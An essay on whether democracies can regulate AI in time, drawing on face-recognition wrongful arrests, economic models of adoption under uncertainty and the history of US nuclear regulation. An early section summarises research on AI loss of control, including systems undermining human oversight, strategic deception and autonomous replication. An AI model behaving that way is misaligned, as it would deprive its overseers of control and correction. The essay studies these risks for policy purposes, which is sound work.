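# Can democracies regulate AI's present harms and its longer-run risks in time? Evidence from nuclear energy, medicine and agriculture

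## What it means for regulation to keep pace

AI regulation consists of the statutes, agency rules and court decisions that limit what people may build with artificial intelligence and how they may use it. Most rules written specifically for AI are only a few years old, and developers release new systems every few months. Keeping pace involves two different problems. A present harm is damage that is already occurring and can be documented. A longer-run risk (some writers say speculative risk) is possible future damage, often large or irreversible, whose probability nobody can estimate from past cases.

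### A wrongful arrest and a loss of control

In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after face recognition software matched him to a suspect in Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, who denies wrongdoing. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge allowed the suit to continue in November 2026, holding that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion.

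Cases like his are few but no longer rare. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, from June 2026, reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The Florida man had told police he was more than 300 miles away at the time of the crime. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* describes a Tennessee woman who was jailed after a false match and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that police treated the match as probable cause and did not look for corroborating evidence, according to McConvey (2026), *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

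To address such a harm, a government needs proof and a remedy. There is a named victim, a defendant, an alibi and a warrant application that a judge can read. The remedy can still be slow, and Osorio waited about two years for a ruling that only allows his lawsuit to continue. A missing rule is not always the problem, either. Osorio alleges in his complaint that the detective's own department already treated face matches as investigative leads and did not allow them to establish identity. If that is right, an officer ignored an existing rule.

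One longer-run risk is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems capable of undermining human oversight, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the access to do so. The report judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones. Some experts find these scenarios implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome.

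No court could settle that disagreement on the present evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. It also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and the field moves quickly. The most awkward finding for regulators is that no study scored high on external validity, meaning whether a laboratory result carries over to real use. Uuk and colleagues suggest that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to run a test that scores high. A government that waits for courtroom proof may therefore get it only after an accident.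 It has to decide without that proof whether to act or leave things alone.

Officials have limited time and money to address both AI's present harms and its longer-run risks. The distraction hypothesis is that attention to the longer-run risks reduces concern about the present harms. Uuk and colleagues take this possibility seriously enough to advise regulators against diverting resources from risks with firmer evidence, but they also advise against dismissing loss of control. Experiments can test whether attention to one set of problems does reduce concern about the other.

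### Who does the regulating

"Government" here covers several institutions that move at different speeds. Legislatures pass statutes, which bind everyone but are slow to write and amend. Agencies fill in the detail under powers granted by a legislature, and they inspect, license and fine. Some also run premarket approval, which bars anyone from selling a product until a public body has judged it acceptable. Courts can act only when someone brings a case, which they then decide on its facts. Elections are the least precise means of control, since voters can replace the people who make the rules but seldom get to choose a particular rule. Local bodies can act in their own areas before a national government has decided what to do.

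One institution can regulate a technology well while others use it with little oversight. In 1922 an American judge refused to admit a polygraph test as evidence, and courts have largely kept the lie detector at the margins of criminal justice ever since. Employers, however, used it widely. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on precedents for governing AI, cites a 1983 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment that more than a million polygraph tests a year were given for hiring outside the federal government. Similarly, judges could police the use of face recognition in arrests while schools, venues and employers adopt it without scrutiny.

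### Why reactors, medicines and crops

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it meets three criteria: it spreads across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that take it up. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples, and AI is a strong candidate. (General-purpose AI is a separate term, for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable of these at a given time.)

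Economists seldom put nuclear energy in this class. Reactors mostly make electricity, which other power stations already made, and most industries never had a reason to develop anything based on reactor technology. Medicine and agriculture are fields containing thousands of technologies, from vaccines to weedkillers, each with its own regulatory history.

Nuclear energy, medicine and agriculture are still worth comparing with AI because of the decisions their regulators faced. Nuclear regulators had to write rules to prevent accidents that had hardly ever happened, while experts disputed the odds. Medicines regulators assess each product before it can be sold, so there is a long record of what they approved and what they held back. Farm chemicals and antibiotics spread across whole countries before anyone understood the damage, and by then many livelihoods depended on them. Electricity and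 computing resemble AI more closely as economic forces, but neither gave governments much practice in responding to a disputed risk of catastrophe.

One weakness of the comparison is that artificial intelligence is harder to define than a reactor an inspector can visit or a pill an inspector can test. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, classes it among "weakly defined" technologies, where a single name covers a changing collection of methods and uses. Rules for "artificial intelligence" as a whole tend to cover too much or too little, and developers can avoid them with small changes.

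### Two reasons why law comes late

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Marchant (2011) gave an influential version of this claim in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, arguing that technologies develop at an accelerating pace while legislatures deadlock, agencies become rigid and courts move slowly. He expected this to leave some problems under rules that no longer fit them and others without meaningful oversight.

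The European Union's AI Act shows that regulation can fall behind technology even when legislators start early. The European Commission published its proposal in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and wrote it for AI systems with specific purposes. According to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), the proposal had no definition of general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook, and negotiators were still arguing over how to cover general-purpose models in the last weeks of 2023.

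Regulatory lag, the time between a stated starting point and a binding rule, is hard to measure because it depends heavily on the starting point chosen. For police face recognition, counting from the first sale to a police force gives a quite different figure from counting from the first documented wrongful arrest. For loss of control of AI, the lag cannot be counted from the first harm because none has occurred.

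In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a deeper difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. As Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), a technology is easiest to control early, when too little is known about its effects to justify controlling it, but by the time the effects are clear, control is expensive and slow. For example, scientists traced Los Angeles smog to exhaust fumes only in the 1950s, when the city already depended on cars. Regulators eventually cleaned up the exhaust, but by then millions of polluting vehicles were on the road and the industry was ready to object.

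People often treat the two ideas as one, but they have different implications. If slowness were the whole problem, a legislature that worked twice as fast would solve half of it. Speed alone doesn't help the regulator Collingridge describes, because a law passed in the first year can only draw on what is known by then.

Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and undo, and to be wary of those with long lead times, huge units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. By that standard, some AI decisions look bad, such as releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download. Nobody can recall such a model, whereas a company can withdraw one that it runs on its own servers. Genus and Stirling object that, although Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a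 say, he never explained how to identify them or how they would prevail against stronger interests.

Regulation can plainly succeed, although the dilemma, taken literally, would make that impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes three kinds of case in which governments in industrial democracies have done well. In the first, the product is new but the way it causes harm is familiar, as with most air pollution. In the second, operators can build precaution into a small number of closely watched facilities, as in aviation and nuclear power. The third is risky scientific research, where public funders can impose conditions or a pause. Hard cases include newly discovered mechanisms of harm and risks that depend on how millions of people choose to use a technology. False face matches are probably among the easier cases, since mistaken identification is an old problem for the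 police and the courts. Loss of control looks hard to regulate in nearly every respect, except that only a limited number of developers can afford to train frontier models.

### Two errors, and what pushes governments towards each

A regulator can fail by false approval, which lets through something harmful, or by false refusal, which blocks or delays something that would have helped. Without better evidence, reducing one error usually increases the other. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society unprotected.

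A rule can also do harm. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, describe how California's flammability standard for furniture fabric became in effect a national one and spread potentially toxic flame retardants through American homes. The harm to health emerged only later. They argue more broadly that statutes persist because businesses organise themselves around a rule and a compliance industry grows up to serve it, which gives some people an interest in keeping the rule whether or not it works.

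Voters and politicians do not weigh the errors evenly. A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster that puts a neglected problem on the political agenda, and it need not kill many people. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is a classic example, and its projected death toll from radiation was zero. Wrongful arrests happen one at a time, in different cities, to people few voters have heard of, so a dozen of them may create less political pressure than one frightening accident at a power station. Loss of control over AI could be worse, because the first event large enough to draw political attention might also be irreversible.

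The precautionary principle is an attempt to act before disaster happens. In its common form, it holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm, but it doesn't specify what action to take. Uuk and colleagues invoke the principle and conclude that governments should pay for better evidence about loss of control over AI. Someone else could use the same principle to argue for a ban. Critics add that refusing a technology can also cause serious and uncertain harm, in which case the principle would also give a reason not to refuse it.

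### Four meanings of keeping pace

People who disagree about whether democracies keep pace are sometimes measuring different things. Keeping pace can mean passing a law early, preventing serious harm with or without a new law, correcting mistakes quickly (including the regulator's own), or keeping the consent of the people who live with a technology to how their government handles it.

Regulation often does well on one of these measures and badly on another. The European Commission was early with its AI proposal but still had to rework it for the models that mattered most. Car makers and regulators addressed exhaust fumes late, but they did correct the mistake. Civilian nuclear power remains widely feared, although it has one of the better safety records in modern industry, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*. The ability to correct mistakes helps little when a harm is irreversible,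 so a good record with face recognition would be almost no evidence of readiness for loss of control over AI.

The EU could update its AI law faster by letting the Commission amend parts of it without the full legislative procedure. Verfassungsblog favours this but concedes that it would reduce democratic legitimacy, though less so because Parliament and the Council could object. Comparisons with autocracies tend to confuse how fast a state regulates AI with how fast it adopts it. Enow, in *The 30-Day problem* (2026), begins from a Pentagon directive that the latest AI models be in use within 30 days of public release, and asks whether democracies can match governments that skip debate and judicial review. A state could meet that deadline every time and be no better at restraining the AI it had adopted.

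There are three competing answers to whether democracies can regulate in time. The first is that they act too late. On this view, institutions move more slowly than technology, as Marchant argues, and by the time they respond, the harm is done or the industry is too entrenched to change.

The second risk is that democracies act too early or too harshly and lose benefits they never see. Dickinson and Frazier argue that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting too soon than by acting too late. They would leave most of AI's problems to the courts and use narrow, temporary statutes where the courts fall short.

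The third is that democracies adapt well enough if oversight is continuous and public. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology bases this largely on the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a citizens' board spent the autumn of 1976 questioning Harvard and MIT scientists about genetic engineering. The city then adopted rules stricter than the federal ones and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

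## Economic models of regulating under uncertainty

A regulator facing the Collingridge dilemma has to compare what would be lost by waiting with the value of what it might learn. Since 2023 several economists have built mathematical models of that comparison for AI. The models cannot forecast anything, because nobody knows the right numbers to put into them, but they show which assumptions favour delay and which favour speed.

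### Waiting for bad news

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors that all use an old technology. A new technology arrives that any sector could adopt and that improves faster than the old one, but it may be dangerous. If it is, a "disaster" will strike at some unknown date, and from then on every sector using the new technology does damage. The harms could include mass unemployment, cyberattacks and disinformation that undermines democracy. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, while others are stuck with the new one. Secondary schools, for instance, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

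A benevolent planner decides when each sector may switch to the technology. Waiting is useful in this model because the bad news arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does, and society loses nothing if the news arrives while no sector is using it.

Let μ be the planner's belief that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is. For as long as nothing bad happens, the belief falls according to the rule

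dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The odds of a disaster are multiplied by e^(−λt) over t quiet years. Suppose the planner starts with a belief of 50%, or odds of one to one, and λ is 0.1, so a disaster would take ten years on average to arrive. Ten quiet years lower the odds to 0.37 to one, or a belief of about 27%. Another ten lower the belief to about 12%.

The planner lets a sector switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

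αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Here Qₒ and Qₙ are the qualities of the old and new technologies, and gₒ and gₙ are their growth rates. α is how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the damage it would do there after a disaster, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and ρ is the planner's discount rate. The bracket adds the two permanent losses of a sector that cannot switch back, which are the output of the old technology and the net damage from the new one. Multiplying this sum by μλη gives an expected loss per year.

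Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example with a 20% initial chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the new technology would then get stuck with it, and damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, so after 20 years without a disaster the new technology is about 13% more productive. In a sector where damage would equal output, the expected loss from getting stuck is by then about 11% of the old technology's output. This is less than the productivity gain, so the sector should switch. Where damage would be three times output, the expected loss is still about 44%, and the sector should wait roughly another 15 years.

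Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up as years pass without a disaster and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. In this example, no sector should switch for about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40.

If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. One reason is that damage rises with the technology's capabilities, so a sector stuck with a fast-improving technology does more and more harm. The other is that when benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, most of their value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it. The faster technology should be introduced earlier, after about 9 years, because it soon outperforms the old one by a wide margin. But by year 30 it should be in only about 14% of sectors, compared with 29% for the slower one.

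In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth justifies slower adoption only if the damage is larger than the technology's output. If the damage is smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption. So anyone who uses the model to argue for slowing AI down because it is improving quickly must also believe that the damage from a disaster would exceed AI's output.

In this model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Suppose that after a disaster a social media platform would do damage worth five times its output but bear only one fifth of that damage, while a logistics firm would do damage worth twice its output and bear all of it. The planner would have the logistics firm adopt first, but without regulation the platform does. Taxing both firms at the same rate delays adoption without changing the order.

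A separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that its firms do not bear, would fix both problems, but it requires detailed knowledge that regulators rarely have. A cruder alternative is to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leave the rest free to choose. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind is always better than doing nothing, at least when sectors differ only in the damage they would do. They see a similar logic in the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They also argue that such rules should change as AI becomes more capable and its risks become clearer.

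### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm comes to light only when people use the technology. His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses x, the share of possible uses to allow. Full use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, greater damage d. The chance of discovering that a harmful technology is harmful before the second period is also x, so wider use makes discovery more likely.

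In an example with a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a discount factor β of 0.9, a gain in the second period counts for 90% of the same gain in the first. A planner who could learn nothing would allow the technology only if the expected damage, 4μ, were less than 1, so the planner's probability of harm, μ, would have to be below 25%.

Learning changes the answer if use can be undone. At a belief of 30%, full use in the first period has an expected payoff of 1 − 1.2, a loss of 0.2. But it also reveals whether the technology is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it is safe, in which case the planner carries on and gains another 1, and that prospect is worth 0.63 today. The total is 0.43, so the planner should go ahead. In general, full adoption pays when

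b − μd + β(1 − μ)b > 0, or μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb)

With these numbers the threshold is 1.9/4.9, or about 39%. (Gans's manuscript of January 2024 prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would make it 61%, but the payoff he sets out gives the plus sign. His printed formulas for irreversible use also contain slips, and the figures below follow from the payoff.)

If use cannot be undone, a planner who discovers harm has to live with whatever level of use the first period established. Provided the planner expands to full use when no bad news comes, the expected payoff is

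x(b − μd) + β[(b − μd) + μx(1 − x)(d − b)]

The last term is the value of learning. It contains both x and 1 − x because the planner needs some use in order to learn, and some part of the economy still free of the technology in order to benefit from the lesson. Learning is therefore worth most when half of the possible uses go ahead. The whole payoff is highest at

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2βμ(d − b))

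At a belief of 20%, the best level of first-period use is about 69%. Full adoption is best only if the belief is below about 15%, and the planner should allow no use if it is above about 29%. The best levels at several beliefs are as follows.

| Belief that the technology is harmful | No learning | Learning, use can be undone | Learning, use cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
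| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gans's model sometimes supports caution. When use is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimist at 20% hold back and a pessimist at 27% try the technology. When use is reversible, the chance to learn can speed up adoption but never slows it.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence of harm arrives without anyone adopting the technology, an assumption Gans calls "lab learning". Under this assumption, it makes sense to wait if use is irreversible, but otherwise the need for evidence is no reason to hurry or delay. Testing before release is already normal for medicines and building materials. Gans expects it to work less well where people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A short trial of generative AI in schools, for example, might show students losing motivation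 because assessment had become harder, but miss new kinds of personal tuition that could develop later.

AI systems can be tried on a limited scale between the laboratory and release to the whole economy. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, so that harms appear while it is still possible to limit them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator decide whether to allow immediate release or require a sandbox (a restricted trial), and then use the results to release or withdraw the system. They prefer this to taxing harm because developers and regulators disagree about the risks, and a regulator cannot observe what a developer expects.

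### When the developer knows more

In Gans's model, the planner learns about harm as soon as the evidence exists. In practice, developers often see that evidence first. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) assumes that the developer learns at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, perhaps because it bears only part of the harm or is racing its competitors. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn, how fast it will learn it, or how much risk it will accept. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

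The proposed policy is a hard quota that the regulator revises as it learns. The developer pays no extra tax for going further up to the quota, but any development or deployment beyond it is illegal. The regulator sets the quota at the level it would choose if it ran the project itself with only its own information, and raises or lowers the quota as it becomes more or less optimistic.

Leaving the developer free below the quota is safe because whenever a developer with a bigger appetite for risk decides to stop, a more cautious regulator with the same information would too. The danger is what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the developer is willing to continue when it is 60% sure that the technology is safe, while the regulator would want 80%. If months without an accident keep the developer's confidence between those levels, it will continue when the regulator would want it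 to stop. If the technology turns out to be harmful, the developer may by then have scaled it far beyond what the regulator would have accepted. A tax may not prevent this, since a sufficiently risk-loving developer will pay it. Without a hard limit, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad if harm outgrows benefit as the technology scales up.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that gradual release is the best way to make AI safe, because developers learn from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that, without strict regulation, a little learning can be worse than none, because it encourages a developer to carry on. They also warn against subsidising firms inside a sandbox, because a firm that would lose its subsidy by stopping is slower to stop after bad news.

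A hard quota causes false refusals. Some developers at the limit will have strong private evidence that their technology is safe, and the regulator would let them continue if it could see that evidence. Because it cannot tell them apart from developers who are only weakly optimistic, it stops both. The more the regulator learns for itself, the less often this happens, which is a practical argument for funding expertise inside government.

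In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning, so that developers and regulators learn both from wider use and from the passage of time. The policy with the best worst-case outcome is a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period, which the regulator again adjusts to new evidence. In a version with a finite number of technology levels, this cap is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower scaling gives governments time to pass laws and researchers time to develop safeguards.

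### When the disaster is extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in the same units as output, so a large enough gain can always make up for it. They acknowledge that this may be wrong for risks to human existence. The economist Charles Jones models that case in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), where AI raises economic growth but has a small probability of killing everyone. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, whether AI should be used in that situation depends heavily on how risk-averse people are and on whether there is a limit to the welfare that consumption can bring.

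A simplified gamble shows why the ceiling matters. Suppose being alive at today's income is worth 5 units of welfare and extinction is worth 0. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a tenfold rise in income adds 2.3 units and would justify accepting up to a 32% chance of extinction. A thousandfold rise would justify accepting up to 58%. Now suppose people are more averse to risk and no amount of income can add more than 1 unit, as with the function 6 − 1/c, where c is income relative to today's. The acceptable risk is then about 15% for a tenfold rise and can never exceed 17%, however much income grows.

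We cannot tell from economic growth alone which of these descriptions is right, and the choice makes an enormous difference. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that Jones also treats the risks as known. His planner decides how much danger to accept, while the planners in the other models decide how to find out how much there is.

### How harm comes to light, and whether use can be undone

Much of Acemoglu and Lensman's disagreement with Gans depends on whether a technology's harms can be discovered without wide use, and whether society can stop using it afterwards. Both questions can be investigated case by case.

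Present harms tend to fit Gans's assumptions. False face matches came to light because police forces used the software on real suspects, and a police force can stop using it. Only the use is reversible, however. The Tennessee woman cannot get back her six months in jail, and Gans's model counts her loss among the harms of learning through use. Use also does not automatically reveal errors. A wrongly arrested person without an alibi may never appear in the statistics, so fast adoption makes sense only alongside good records of what goes wrong.

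Irreversible risks fit Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions better, though still loosely. An open-weight release is permanent, and after a loss of control there may be no second period in which to apply the lesson. But under their learning rule, every year without a disaster is equally reassuring, and a decade without one from weak AI systems is poor evidence about much stronger systems. Given Uuk and colleagues' doubts about laboratory evidence, a government may be unable to learn enough about the most dangerous capabilities either by waiting or by trying them out.

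A single technology can therefore warrant both policies. A government could let hospitals and offices adopt an AI model quickly, with close monitoring and a working way to withdraw it, while limiting how fast developers scale up the underlying system or whether they may publish its weights. This is an inference from the economic models' assumptions, and none of the papers derives it. It also presumes that regulators can separate decisions about adoption from decisions about scaling and release, which is hard when both involve the same AI model.

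### A planner without voters

All these models assume a planner or regulator who wants the best outcome for society and faces neither elections nor lobbyists. They also leave out rival governments, which might press ahead while one country waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that where to set a speed limit, who should set it and how to enforce it are questions for democratic deliberation.

The omission matters most for reversibility. Gans's argument for fast adoption relies on the planner withdrawing the technology once harm appears. By then, a real government would face companies that have invested in it, workers and customers who depend on it, and voters who may punish a visible loss more than they reward an avoided harm. Even a use that is technically easy to undo may therefore be almost impossible to undo politically. With the numbers above, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 35%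 should allow the technology everywhere if sure of being able to withdraw it, but should not allow it at all if sure of being unable to.

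## The history of nuclear energy regulation

Unlike the planners in the economic models, the first American nuclear regulator had rival countries to beat and an industry to promote. For 20 years, Congress expected it to build up the same industry that it policed.

### From secrecy to a power race

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Act created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and did not allow private nuclear power stations. Whole categories of nuclear information were "born secret", meaning they stayed classified until an official reviewed and released them.

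Secrecy did little to stop the spread of the bomb. Within a few years the Soviet Union had built both fission and fusion weapons, with help from wartime spies. Soviet physicists had also noticed when American physicists stopped publishing on fission early in the Second World War. They took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow to act. In the United States, according to Issues in Science and Technology, officials used classification against their critics. Lawyers defending scientists accused of communist sympathies were often denied the relevant information, supposedly for reasons of national security.

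In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress reversed its earlier policy and opened nuclear technology to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes this change mostly to the Cold War, since forecasts showed no urgent need for the electricity. One member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) warned that if the Soviet Union won the "nuclear power race", countries that needed energy would drift towards it. The Act made the AEC responsible for continuing to make weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

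### One agency to promote and to protect

AEC officials knew that a bad accident could destroy the industry, but they worried more that strict regulation would stop it from developing. They also had little operating experience and several competing reactor designs to assess, so they judged each application separately, in two steps. A company could start building once the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, but needed a second licence to run the finished plant. This let construction begin before important safety questions were resolved.

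The AEC's jobs came into conflict almost at once. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the AEC that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The AEC's chairman had already accepted an invitation to the groundbreaking. The commissioners refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, offered it to Congress only in confidence, and approved construction by three votes to one. One commissioner who voted in favor said that waiting for better assurance "might delay a very important program". Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

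Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee overseeing the AEC, asked his staff whether a separate agency should handle regulation. They advised against it, mainly because too few qualified people were available to staff one. Anderson settled for making the expert panel's reports public and requiring a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked both measures but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill it badly wanted.

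That bill became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, which was more than any other American industry could get but clearly too little for a major accident. General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant it was building unless Congress helped. The Act added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to limit how much the government could owe.

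The AEC's own study that year estimated the property damage from a worst-case accident at $7 billion, so the cover was about 8% of that. Congress could vote more money after an accident, but victims had no guarantee that it would. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a dangerous technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. The Price-Anderson Act limited nuclear firms' share of the damage by law, on the grounds that there might otherwise be no industry.

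The industry then grew much faster than its regulator. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Manufacturers had experience only with plants of about 200 megawatts or less, but were soon selling plants of 800 to 1,000 megawatts. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload grew sevenfold, and the average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months. The AEC already had the power to act but was short of engineers, so faster legislation would not have helped much.

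The bigger reactors also brought a new danger. Until 1966, experts had relied on the containment building, the heavy shell around a reactor, to hold in radioactivity even if everything else failed. They then realised that the molten core of a large reactor might get through it. Public safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which hardly anyone had tested. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tried it on a model core nine inches long, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had let the coolant escape.

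The model was a poor likeness of a real reactor, and the test proved little either way. But the AEC had been diverting money from this kind of research to breeder reactors, and it now kept the results from Congress while it rushed out interim standards. When the news got out, the AEC had to hold public hearings that lasted 135 days. It also lost a court case over its neglect of environmental reviews. Walker and Wellock, who worked as historians for the agency's successor, point out that the AEC's staff had often imposed strict requirements over the industry's protests. By then few critics were inclined to credit the agency for this.

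In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, assigning promotion to a new energy agency and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics of nuclear power had wanted an independent regulator, while President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, hoped a separate agency would issue licences faster. Anderson's staff had considered the same reform 18 years earlier.

### Putting odds on an accident that had never happened

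Early regulators avoided probabilities for most purposes. They imagined the worst accidents they found credible and required several independent layers of protection against them, an approach called defence in depth. But this approach did not measure how safe a reactor was, which politicians and the public wanted to know.

According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, the 1957 study estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people and injure 43,000. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on how likely this was and got a figure of about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the true number or ever would. A 1965 update raised the possible deaths to 45,000 because reactors had become larger.

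The AEC hoped that better probabilities would make the update less alarming. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that one method suggested a major accident would occur no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which could still mean two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. AEC staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not release the update until 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

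By then the Atomic Energy Commission had hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to study the risk of reactor accidents more thoroughly. His *Reactor Safety Study* took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant, a method that estimates the chance of a rare disaster from the failure rates of ordinary parts.

Analysts begin with an event tree. This starts from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. For each system they draw a fault tree, which traces the ways it could fail back to pumps, valves and human mistakes. There are records of how often pumps and valves break, so the analysts can estimate the reliability of a system that has never failed as a whole. The yearly frequency of one path to disaster is

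F = f × p₁ × p₂ × …

where f is how often the initial failure happens and each p is the chance that a safety system then fails, given what has already gone wrong. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, that path leads to a melted core once in 100,000 years. Adding up all the paths gives the total frequency of core melts. Analysts then estimate the harm by combining the size of each possible release with data on weather and on where people live.

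The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, this meant a one in 200 chance of a melt each year, or about 14% over 30 years. That was far higher than AEC officials had usually assumed. But the study estimated that most melts would kill nobody. It put the chance that those 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people.

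A panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound. They could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure that the study greatly understated its own uncertainty.

One reason was common-cause failure, where a single event disables several safeguards at once. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. A one-in-1,000 chance of a fire that destroys both makes joint failure about 11 times as likely. In 1975, a technician looking for air leaks with a candle had set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire burned for over seven hours and almost disabled one reactor's safety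 equipment.

Lewis and colleagues also noted that no one can prove that a list of possible accidents is complete, and they objected to the study's executive summary, the only part most politicians read. Its charts compared reactor accidents with air crashes and dam failures by counting deaths soon after the accident. Further on, the summary estimated that a one-in-a-million reactor accident would cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total.

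*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., defended the study's basic conclusion. Drawing on work by the electricity industry's research institute, it argued that the estimated risk was most likely 12 times too high. It also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so both sides agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

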